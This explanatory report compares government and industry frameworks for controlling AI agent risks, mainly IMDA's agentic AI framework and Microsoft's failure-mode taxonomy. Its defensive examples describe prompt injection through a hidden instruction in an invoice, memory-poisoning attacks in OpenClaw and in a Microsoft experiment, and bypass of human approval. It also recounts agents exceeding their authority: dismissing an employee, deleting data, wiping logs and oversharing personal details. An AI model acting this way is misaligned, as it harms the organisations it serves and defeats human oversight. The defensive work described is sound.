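# Government and industry frameworks for controlling the risks of AI agents, beyond OWASP

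## Agents, their controls and the kinds of document that govern them

An AI agent is software built on a generative AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal a user has set. A chatbot can answer a question about an unpaid invoice, but an agent with the right access can find the invoice, record it and pay it. Since 2025 governments, standards bodies and companies have published guidance on how much access organisations should give agents and who is responsible for the results. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. The definition above follows the features that IMDA finds common to most agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from six national cyber security agencies,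 puts more emphasis on an agent's ability to pursue vague goals without anyone spelling out the steps.

Suppose a company uses an agent for accounts payable, the work of checking and paying suppliers' bills. Each month 1,000 invoices arrive by email, and for each one the agent writes one ledger entry and makes one payment. It also makes 20 changes a month to suppliers' bank details, bringing the total to 2,020 changes to the company's records and money. The changes to bank details matter disproportionately because one wrong account number diverts every later payment to that supplier.

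The model inside this agent only produces text. A layer of software around it, the harness, gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. The harness supplies the model with a description of each tool, such as one that creates a payment and needs a supplier number, an amount and a date. After processing an invoice, the model outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and fills in those values. The harness passes the tool call to the payment system together with the agent's credentials, a key or token that identifies the requester. If the credentials permit a payment, the payment system makes it and returns a confirmation, which the harness adds to the model's input before the next step. None of these steps checks whether the invoice is genuine unless someone has added that check. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol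 (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to external tools and data.

An agent's tools and its permissions on them determine its action-space, IMDA's term for the range of actions it can take. Autonomy is a separate property, meaning how far the agent decides for itself how to act, given its instructions and the level of human involvement. An accounts-payable agent that can do everything described above, but must wait for a clerk at each step, has a wide action-space and little autonomy. If the agent can only read invoices, but chooses which to look into and in what order, it has a narrow action-space and more autonomy. The idea of a tool list fits computer-use agents poorly, because their main tool is a whole computer and browser, and they can click and type wherever a person could.

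### The basic controls

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The accounts-payable agent needs to create payments to suppliers already on file, but it doesn't need access to the payroll or the power to delete ledger entries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case in which this principle is ignored. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program to use its greater rights on their behalf.

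In that scenario the audit records look legitimate, because every fraudulent action carries a trusted agent's name. Agent identity partly solves this by tying an agent's credentials and logged actions to a distinct, verifiable identity. IMDA recommends that each identity be unique, cryptographically verifiable and traceable to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and that the record show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. An auditor can tell the accounts-payable agent's payments from a clerk's only if the two have separate logins. An identity does not stop an attacker who has stolen the credentials, though, and the agencies warn that long-lived keys shared among several agents are easy to steal.

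A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to stop an agent's actions from affecting other systems. The company could have its agent open invoice attachments in a sandbox without a network connection, so that a malicious file cannot send data out. A sandbox can cover only part of the agent's work, because making payments requires affecting another system.

An approval gate, or human-in-the-loop control, holds an action until a human authorises it. The agencies advise putting gates on actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In accounts payable, the obvious action to gate is a change of bank details, which a clerk can check by ringing the supplier on a number already on file. But the clerk may no longer make that call ten months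 later, at the two-hundredth request.

Logging records what the agent did, with which tool and on whose authority. It prevents nothing by itself, but it lets an investigator work out which of the 1,000 payments went astray. The log also needs protection from the agent. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any deletion request until a human has reviewed it.

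How a company builds these controls matters as much as which ones it picks. A structural control is a limit that the system around the model enforces, such as a missing permission, so it doesn't depend on the model's compliance. A prompt-layer control is a limit stated in the agent's instructions, which the model may ignore or lose track of. For the accounts-payable agent, a prompt-layer control would be an instruction not to change bank details without approval. The structural version would be credentials without permission to write to the bank-details field.

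An invoice might contain hidden instructions to update the supplier's account number before paying. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if they came from its user. A sentence in the prompt forbidding the change works only if the model follows it instead of the hidden instructions, whereas an agent without permission to edit account numbers can't make the change whichever it follows.

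An approval gate can be either a prompt-layer control or a structural one. If the instructions tell the agent to ask first and nothing else enforces it, the gate is a prompt-layer control. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent, IMDA advises enforcing human approval at the system level where possible, since guardrails in the prompt "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'". IMDA generally prefers structural limits, especially for higher-risk actions, but makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, which a model may detect better. A structural limit such as a missing permission also blocks the 20 genuine changes of bank details along with the fraudulent one, so the company has to find another way to make them. And it doesn't stop the agent from paying a forged invoice from a supplier already on file, because that payment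 is within the agent's permissions.

### Four kinds of document

The published guidance comes in four kinds, and their purposes differ enough that a line-by-line comparison can mislead.

A governance framework for deployers sets out how an organisation that runs agents should decide which uses to allow, who is responsible for them and where people must step in. IMDA's framework is the clearest example, and it includes an illustrative division of duties among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. The Agentic Trust Framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is another example.

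A taxonomy of failures names and sorts the ways agents go wrong. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published one in April 2025. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents it as an aid for security professionals and machine learning engineers. A second edition in June 2026 added seven categories, and Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the result as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Readers are meant to work out whether each category of failure can occur in their own system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes widely used lists of the main security risks in software, including one for language-model applications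 and one for agents. Several of the documents covered here draw on these lists.

A threat model is a structured account of how a particular system could fail or come under attack, used to choose controls. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO, a method for producing threat models in which the analyst works through an agent's architecture layer by layer and then looks at how the layers interact. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* page describes a version 2.0 with ten layers instead of the original seven. IMDA explains that an ordinary risk assessment alone might stop at "data breach, medium likelihood", while a threat model adds concrete sequences of steps that an attacker might take. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through the system.

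A catalogue of security controls is a reference list from which an organisation selects. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, for example, has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). The control overlays from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which adapt a general catalogue to AI systems, also fit this category. The addendum on securing agentic AI from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, mostly fit it too.

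The hidden text in the invoice shows how the four kinds of document fit together. A taxonomy names the attack, prompt injection, which gives the company a reason to look for it. A threat model traces the attack's path from the email, through the model, to the tool that changes bank details. A catalogue lists controls to put on that path, such as a narrower permission or an approval gate. A governance framework leads the company to name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

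A control may therefore be missing from one of these documents because it lies outside the document's purpose. A taxonomy, for example, doesn't need to specify who approves a payment. IMDA prints only a short table of sample technical controls and refers readers to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and GovTech for fuller lists, so a control's absence from that table is weak evidence that IMDA considers it unimportant. An omission is more significant when it falls within the document's subject, such as when a catalogue of agent controls has nothing on shutting an agent down.

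These kinds of document overlap in practice. Microsoft's taxonomy comes with recommended mitigations. The six agencies' guidance covers risks, governance and technical controls, and marks which practices are for developers, vendors and operators. A company that buys its agent will find most of the practices it has to carry out in the parts on deployment and operation.

### Versions and legal force

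Several of these documents changed in mid-2026, and some of their cross-references are out of date. IMDA's text of 20 May links to the consultation draft of the addendum on securing agentic AI, but the final version came out on 17 June 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia, a network of law firms, dates the consultation to the last months of 2025. In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed version or date.

| Document | Issuer | Current version and date | Intended reader | Legal force |
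|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA | Version 1.5, 20 May 2026, updated 5 June 2026 | Organisations deploying agents, whether their own or a vendor's | Voluntary |
| Taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems | Microsoft | Version 2.0, 4 June 2026 | Security professionals and machine learning engineers | None (company publication) |
| MAESTRO | Cloud Security Alliance | Version 2.0, – (first version 6 February 2025) | Security engineers, AI researchers and developers | None (industry guidance) |
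| Agentic Trust Framework | Cloud Security Alliance | – | Organisations running agents | None (industry guidance) |
| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies | 1 May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Voluntary |
| Addendum on securing agentic AI | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Final version, 17 June 2026 | System owners | Voluntary |
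| Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | GovTech | – | Organisations choosing technical controls | Voluntary |
| Control overlays for AI systems | NIST | – | Organisations securing AI systems | Voluntary for private companies |

All of this guidance is voluntary for a private company. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the addendum's measures as voluntary, and the six agencies disclaim liability for any loss from relying on their advice. An unsigned wiki page, *CSA MAESTRO / CSA Agentic Trust Framework*, describes the Agentic Trust Framework as guidance with no standard to certify against. Voluntary guidance can still carry some legal weight. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether or not they follow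 the framework. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, adds that certain AI laws give companies a safe harbour from liability if they follow recognised governance practices.

Binding law adds duties for some uses. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score individuals' credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It also requires deployers to assign that oversight to competent people. The high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The Act does not list paying suppliers' invoices as a high-risk use, so these duties would not ordinarily apply to the accounts-payable agent.

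## Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched version 1.0 of the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The launch release from her ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises on deploying agents responsibly. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after IMDA received feedback from more than 60 companies. It kept the four-part structure, and its additions include guidance on risks that arise when several agents interact, new risk factors such as system complexity, and ways to check whether human reviewers are still paying attention. IMDA also added advice on choosing between types of control, 13 case studies from companies and public bodies, and one of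 its own on OpenClaw.

Version 1.5 is the latest edition, but the government is reviewing its policy on agents. In October, Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* the ministry's position that existing guidelines cover the risks of agents in the meantime. The same week, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) covered Teo's remarks on high-risk uses. On 4 November, Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners to develop safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

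### Four levels of human involvement

A company can adjust an agent's action-space and autonomy separately. IMDA illustrates this with a software-engineering agent. In the most restricted version, the agent can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read any of them. With more autonomy but no power to write, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault. With a larger action-space but little autonomy, it can browse the web and change files, but a human approves each step or the agent follows a fixed procedure. With a large action-space and high autonomy, it writes, tests and deploys code by itself.

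An agent's autonomy depends partly on its instructions. It has few decisions to make if it is given a detailed procedure, but plans the whole job if it is told to use its own judgement. Autonomy also depends on how much humans are involved. IMDA gives four levels of involvement, citing a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The last column of the table applies these levels to the accounts-payable agent and its 2,020 changes a month.

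| Level | When a human approves | Approvals a month in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | 2,020, plus one for every lookup |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; the human can also step in at any time | 2,020 |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount | 20 changes of bank details, plus any payments above the limit |
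| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions afterwards | None |

For this agent, the first two levels are almost the same, because everything it does apart from reading is a database entry or a payment. The workload drops only at the third level, where the company has to decide which actions are critical. The table counts changes to bank details as critical. A company that counted only large payments would let these changes through, even though they are the most useful to a thief. IMDA doesn't say how much risk calls for which level, and a company can use different levels for different actions by the same agent.

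### Assess and bound the risks upfront

IMDA groups its recommendations into four dimensions and treats them as a loop, so an organisation that finds an anomaly during monitoring returns to its risk assessment. That assessment, part of the first dimension, covers factors that affect the impact and likelihood of a failure.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
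| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data, especially if the agent's memory persists across sessions |
| Access to external systems | Both | Internal or sandboxed tools | Third-party services and the open web |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Read-only access, a few set tools | Write access, or use of a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
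| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a written procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Picking action points out of a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Agent built and maintained in-house | Vendor's agent with limited transparency |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working through a sequence | Several agents that hand work to one another |

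Impact roughly corresponds to an agent's action-space, and likelihood to its autonomy. Removing a tool mostly limits how much harm a mistake can do, while a stricter procedure mostly makes mistakes rarer. Access to external systems affects both likelihood and impact, because an agent that reads the web is more exposed to prompt injection, and one that sends data to outside services can leak it or overload those services with requests.

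The accounts-payable agent is high-risk on many of these rows because it reads email from outsiders, writes to the ledger and moves money that may be hard to recover. But IMDA gives no weights or cut-off scores and says the list isn't exhaustive, so two careful companies could rate the same agent differently. IMDA also warns that some jobs suit a fixed workflow better than an agent.

Once a company has chosen a use for an agent, it can limit the agent's tools, its autonomy and what it can damage. A coding assistant that already has up-to-date documentation may not need web search, and one agent needn't serve both the IT helpdesk and human resources. IMDA recommends that companies have a way to take malfunctioning agents offline and use self-contained environments for risky work such as running code. The Singapore bank OCBC describes a strict version of these limits at its private-banking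 subsidiary. Agents there read tax filings and other documents and draft a memo on the source of a customer's wealth. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and staff review the draft and make every decision.

IMDA recommends that an agent's authorisations last only for a set time or session, that it be unable to pass them to another agent, and that it have an explicit route for requesting more access. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a clerk who can't open the payroll can't use an agent to open it. All agent identities should come from one central system, which helps the organisation find and remove forgotten agents.

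IMDA admits that current identity systems don't handle all of this well. Most grant fixed permissions to one identifiable user, but an agent may serve several people with different rights, or start other agents and delegate work to them. IMDA presents its advice as an interim measure while the industry develops new standards.

In one case study, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, tightly restricts the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies the employee records the agent can use, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. Salaries and account numbers stay inside that hardware, so a prompt injection can't extract them from the agent's context. But the ceiling alone wouldn't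 catch an error in how the agent divides the money.

Some risk will remain after all this, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable.

### The Dayos tiers

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, told IMDA how it graded the tasks handled by its own IT support agent. The company replaced its ticketing software with the agent in 45 days and reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs. Before launch, it scored each type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

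| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Accounting-code updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
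| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

Out of every 1,000 tickets, the agent handles about 600 without an engineer, engineers approve its fixes for about 300, and people do the work on the other 100. A designated reviewer audits a cross-section of tier 1 actions biweekly, looking at the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence scores. That record is weaker evidence than it may seem because, as IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework, a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

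Dayos argues that tier 1 errors do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. This is doubtful for password resets and access requests. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. The tiers also depend on the agent correctly judging each ticket's urgency and complexity. If it mistakes a permission change for a routine access request, the tier system won't prevent the change unless the agent's credentials also lack permission to make it.

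The account gives no error rate, so it can't show whether the tiers were set well. IMDA presents it as an illustration, and the framework doesn't require three tiers or any particular share of work in each. The three questions are still a practical way to rate each action separately instead of rating the whole agent. For the accounts-payable agent, ledger entries would probably fall in a low tier and changes of bank details in a high one.

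### Make humans meaningfully accountable

The second dimension covers responsibility and approval. IMDA describes a supply chain of model developers, platform providers, the system providers or app developers who build agents, suppliers of tools such as MCP servers, the deployer, and the end users. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a company that builds its own agent is both system provider and deployer.

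Deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, so much of IMDA's advice covers what they should get from other parties. Contracts should cover security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection. The deployer should also ask for features that let it monitor and restrict the agent, such as narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity token for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't provide them, IMDA suggests finding an alternative, building the agent in-house or keeping it away from sensitive data. IMDA doesn't propose how the vendor and deployer should share a loss. For a small company with little bargaining power over a large vendor, limiting what it uses the agent for may be the only realistic option.

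In IMDA's example of how an organisation might divide responsibility internally, senior leaders decide which uses to permit and what data agents may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find weaknesses, and users follow the policies and report faults. For its report-drafting agents, the professional services firm PwC Singapore adds a "use case owner", who is accountable for the application's responsible use and for ensuring that human oversight is in place.

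IMDA recommends approval gates for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions for which users have set their own limits, such as purchases above a certain amount

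This list sets no minimum amount for payments, so accounts payable would need 1,000 approvals a month. Yet at the third level of involvement, an agent may make smaller payments without asking. IMDA doesn't reconcile the two, and it concedes that humans can't continuously oversee every workflow at scale. In practice, the company will have to set its own threshold.

An approval request should be short and clear and should state the risk, because a reviewer can't easily use pages of raw logs. A yes or no is enough for opening a database. For a complicated plan, it may work better to let the reviewer edit it before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification.

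The Chinese technology company Tencent makes and uses a coding agent, CodeBuddy, whose approval gates vary with risk. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command, a text instruction to the operating system, can be permanent for that command or project. Permanent permissions reduce interruptions, but attackers can exploit them, so Tencent monitors for suspicious additions to approved commands. For example, if a developer has approved a command that fetches a web page and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

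Reviewers can still end up approving everything. IMDA calls automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far, a growing concern, and version 1.5 adds two measures for spotting it. The first is the override rate, or how often reviewers reject or modify the agent's actions. A low rate may mean they are approving actions without properly checking them. The second is how long each review takes, since very quick approvals may point to automation bias or fatigue. Organisations can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

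These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a clerk approves all 200 changes of bank details that the accounts-payable agent proposes over ten months. The override rate is zero, either because the clerk checked every change and found it genuine or because the clerk approved them carelessly. Response time helps a little, since a clerk who approves in four seconds can't have telephoned the supplier. IMDA sets no target for either measure, and says reviewers also need training in how agents fail and enough expertise to judge the work.

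Automated monitoring should support the reviewers, for instance by flagging repeated failed tool calls. IMDA also recommends denying actions by default when the approval process breaks down, such as when no supervisor is reachable or no approval policy covers the action. For the accounts-payable agent, this might delay payments over a holiday, but a late payment usually costs less than a fraudulent one.

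### Implement technical controls and processes

IMDA also prefers structural controls when an agent must follow a set procedure, because building the sequence into the workflow is more robust than describing it in the prompt. In accounts payable, for example, the harness could block any payment call until a separate program had matched the invoice to a purchase order. Different users also write prompt-layer controls differently, whereas a system-level rule can apply to everyone.

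Fixed rules set before launch won't catch everything, so IMDA also recommends controls that intervene while the agent is working, such as limits on how often it can use a tool. A cap of 100 payments a day would rarely affect a company that makes 1,000 a month, but it would slow down a hijacked agent.

IMDA's sample controls also show a limit to the preference for structural controls. For tools, IMDA suggests strict input formats and no write access to sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it. For MCP, it suggests a whitelist of trusted servers and a sandbox for any code. For several agents working together, it suggests fixed message formats and limits on shared memory. But for planning, it suggests prompting the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions, prompting it to summarise its understanding before proceeding, and logging the plan for the user to evaluate.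 The first two are prompt-layer controls, and the third relies on a person reading the log. It's hard to do much better, because a bad plan can consist entirely of steps the agent has permission to take.

A company can sometimes avoid the choice by changing what the agent reads. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore compliance-software company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires from a client's past answers and policies. Early versions drew on expired documents. The developers organised the sources by version and expiry date so that the system supplied only current ones, instead of telling the agent to watch for old files.

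IMDA recommends that companies test an agent before launch to check whether it completes the task, follows policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs and handles errors. The tests should cover the whole workflow, not only the final result, because an agent can pay the right invoice after skipping a required approval. They should also use varied data and run several times, since the same input can lead to different actions. If several agents work together, the company should test them separately and as a group.

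A trial by Google and three Singapore government bodies found problems of this kind in computer-use agents. In one task, an agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything it had. In another task, the agent tested the safety of chatbots, and the testers built a malicious chatbot that told it to visit arbitrary web addresses. In some instances, it did. IMDA's summary doesn't give the rate of either failure.

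After testing, a company should roll out an agent gradually, and can control the rollout by user, tool or system. GovTech started with two coding agents in October 2025, for its own employees only, on lower-risk systems and with no MCP connections. It is now extending the agents to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow, and adding approved MCP servers one at a time. Constant approval requests had burdened its developers, so it let them choose sandboxes in which the agent can run some commands without approval. This replaces some human checks with a structural limit, which seems a good trade when the work can be done inside a sandbox.

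Once the agent is running, the company has to decide what each alert should trigger. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while high-priority ones may need to halt the agent until someone has reviewed them. For a catastrophic malfunction or compromise, IMDA advises companies to consider terminating the agent and using a fallback, but it doesn't specify how quickly termination should work or who should have the authority to order it.

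IMDA also suggests a light process for minor changes to an agent, such as refining a prompt, and a full governance review for a new model or more autonomy. This works if the important limits are built into the system rather than written in the prompt. If a company relies on a sentence in the prompt to protect suppliers' bank details, a "minor" edit could remove that protection.

### Enable end-user responsibility

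The fourth dimension distinguishes two groups of users. People outside an organisation who deal with its agent, such as customers talking to a service agent, mainly need information. IMDA recommends telling them that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which human to contact if it goes wrong. Workday, which sells finance and personnel software, publishes factsheets for its internal agents that also list what the agents can't do, such as make hiring decisions.

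Employees who use agents in their work also need training, including on common failures such as an agent getting stuck in a loop after an error. Version 1.5 gives more attention to the loss of skills. If agents take over entry-level tasks, new staff may never learn to do them, and the organisation may be unable to carry on when an agent fails. For example, an accounts department whose staff no longer know how to pay suppliers by hand would find it hard to switch off a faulty agent. IMDA recommends that organisations identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough practice to keep them.

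### The OpenClaw case study

OpenClaw is a harder test of the framework than most of the company examples because it reached a large public with few built-in restrictions. People instruct the assistant through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can draft emails, manage calendars, search the web and debug code, and users can extend it by downloading "skills", which are files of instructions for particular tasks. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, dates OpenClaw's release to November 2025, while Microsoft puts the launch in January 2026.

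Microsoft cites an audit from shortly after OpenClaw's launch that found 512 vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. Within the first week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking access keys and other credentials. The skills marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some of them credential stealers posing as trading bots. IMDA cites a security company that found 341 malicious skills on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. It also reports that by late April a public catalogue of software flaws had more than 400 entries for OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated high and more than 10 critical. These counts measure different things at different times, so they don't show whether the software was getting safer. Its developers have fixed many of the flaws, but researchers keep finding new ones.

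Some of the trouble came from OpenClaw's design. By default, it has the same privileges as the user account that installed it, including access to stored passwords and keys. In a shared Slack channel, it may take instructions from anyone present. Its long-term memory also allows memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants hostile content that affects later sessions. In IMDA's example, the attacker plants one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and another to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks harmless, but together they make the agent send the company's data to the attacker the next time someone asks for a report.

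IMDA advises against using the open-source version in mission-critical environments or with sensitive data, which rules it out for accounts payable. For people who use it, IMDA recommends running several narrow agents instead of one with access to everything, and running them on a dedicated device or separate cloud machine instead of someone's main computer. An ordinary container may not isolate the agent well enough, because containers share parts of the host operating system and an attacker can sometimes break out.

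The case study is more specific than the main framework about where to put controls. IMDA says that the kill switch, logging and rules for outbound connections belong in a separate layer that the agent can't reach or change, since an agent that can turn off its own kill switch "is not contained". The agent also shouldn't hold real credentials. It sends requests with a placeholder, and a separate service swaps in a short-lived key from a secure store. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't steal a key from it, although the agent may still be able to misuse whatever the service lets through.

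IMDA also recommends trying to break these controls before launch. Testers should ask the agent to open files it shouldn't be able to reach, and check what happens when a human refuses a request. For example, an agent told to "clean up the folder" should pause and show what it plans to delete. If an attacker does get in, the organisation should rebuild the agent from a clean copy and check its memory and any connected services, because poisoned memory survives a restart.

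Two weeks later the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) condensed this advice into separate lists for individuals and organisations. For individuals it recommends the simpler measures, such as using an account without administrator rights and installing only trusted skills. For organisations it adds the outbound proxy, the short-lived credentials and the rebuild procedure. The agency also tells organisations to verify for themselves whether newer variants, such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, meet their security needs.

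## Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes and the mitigations it recommends

Microsoft's taxonomy starts from the ways agents fail, rather than from the job a company wants an agent to do, as IMDA's framework does. The taxonomy's second edition draws on a year of attacks on working agents by Microsoft's AI Red Team. The failure the team exploited most consistently was the bypass of human approval, the safeguard IMDA recommends for high-stakes and irreversible actions.

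### Version 1.0

Bryan, Severi and colleagues published the first edition of Microsoft's taxonomy, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. They interviewed outside developers of agents and worked with teams across Microsoft, including several that were building agents. They also attacked existing systems, reviewed code and threat models, and consulted researchers about designs still in development. They used failure mode and effects analysis, which involves listing each way a system can fail and tracing the consequences. Much of the taxonomy was a forecast, because few companies were running agents at the time.

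The first edition sorts 27 failure modes into security failures and safety failures. A security failure is a loss of the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as when an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. A safety failure harms users or society, and it can happen without an attacker. The taxonomy also separates failures that are new with agents from those that already existed in other AI systems but are more likely or more damaging in agents.

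| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 4 failure modes, including the loss of an organisation's knowledge and agents that put their objective ahead of people's safety | 6 failure modes, including rogue agents that join a group and agents that impersonate others |
| Known, but worse with agents | 7 failure modes, including hallucination, misread instructions and approval requests too vague to be meaningful | 10 failure modes, including prompt injection, memory poisoning, bypass of human approval and excessive permissions |

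All six new security failures mainly concern systems where several agents work together. In one of the paper's scenarios, an attacker adds ten agents to a group that decides by consensus, and all ten vote the same way. A company with a single accounts-payable agent can largely ignore that scenario. Most of its security problems would be ones chatbots already had, but with more at stake. If a chatbot gives a clerk the wrong account number, the clerk may notice before paying, whereas an agent may simply make the payment.

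Several of the scenarios involve no attacker. A manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee. A database agent deletes all the old entries to make room for new ones. In a third, an organisation hands its financial records to an agent whose supplier then goes out of business, and nobody on the staff knows how to produce the accounts. Least privilege would prevent the dismissal but not the loss of accounting knowledge.

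The mitigations in version 1.0 cover seven areas: identity, memory, control flow, isolation, the user interface, logging and prompt injection. Much of this resembles IMDA's later advice, such as giving each agent a unique identity and logging which agent did what. Control flow means the order of an agent's steps. Bryan and colleagues recommend fixed rules that require certain checks and limit which tools the agent can use in particular circumstances. In accounts payable, for example, the harness could withdraw the payment tool whenever the agent opens an attachment from an unknown sender. They acknowledge that such rules take away some of the freedom that makes agents useful, and leave the trade-off to each developer.

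Microsoft gives memory more attention than IMDA does, and supports its advice with an experiment. It built an email assistant that decided for itself what to remember, and planted a hostile instruction in the assistant's memory. The assistant forwarded confidential correspondence to an outsider in four of ten relevant tests. In the other six, it hadn't consulted its memory before replying. When Microsoft changed the prompt to encourage the assistant to check its memory first, the attack's success rate rose above 80%. The assistant handled unrelated emails normally throughout, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

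Ten test emails and one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, are too few to estimate how often this would happen in a current product. The more useful result is that a prompt meant to make the assistant more thorough also made the attack more effective. Bryan and colleagues recommend that an agent get outside authorisation before it stores anything, and that the system check a memory's relevance and accuracy before the agent acts on it. In accounts payable, the company could require a clerk to confirm any standing rule about a supplier before the agent stores it.

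### Why Microsoft revised the taxonomy

Microsoft gives four reasons for the second edition. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw spread faster than security specialists could prepare for them. MCP became the usual way to connect models to tools, and the public catalogue of software flaws gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. Computer-use agents moved from research into ordinary business use, and version 1.0 had no category for attacks on them. The AI Red Team also had, by then, twelve months of results from deployed agents.

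Microsoft says these results confirmed some of the first edition's predictions and falsified others. Its announcement doesn't identify the falsified ones, which a company that had planned its defences around version 1.0 would want to know. One forecast held up well. In May 2025 Pete Bryan, who led the work, listed the more immediate problems as agent compromise, prompt injection, bypass of human approval and memory poisoning, according to *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025). The last three appeared at high or very high frequency in the red team's later results. However, the same team made the forecast and ran the tests, so it may have looked hardest for the failures it expected.

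### The seven added failure modes

The illustrations in the table are hypothetical and use everyday office tasks.

| Failure mode | What happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
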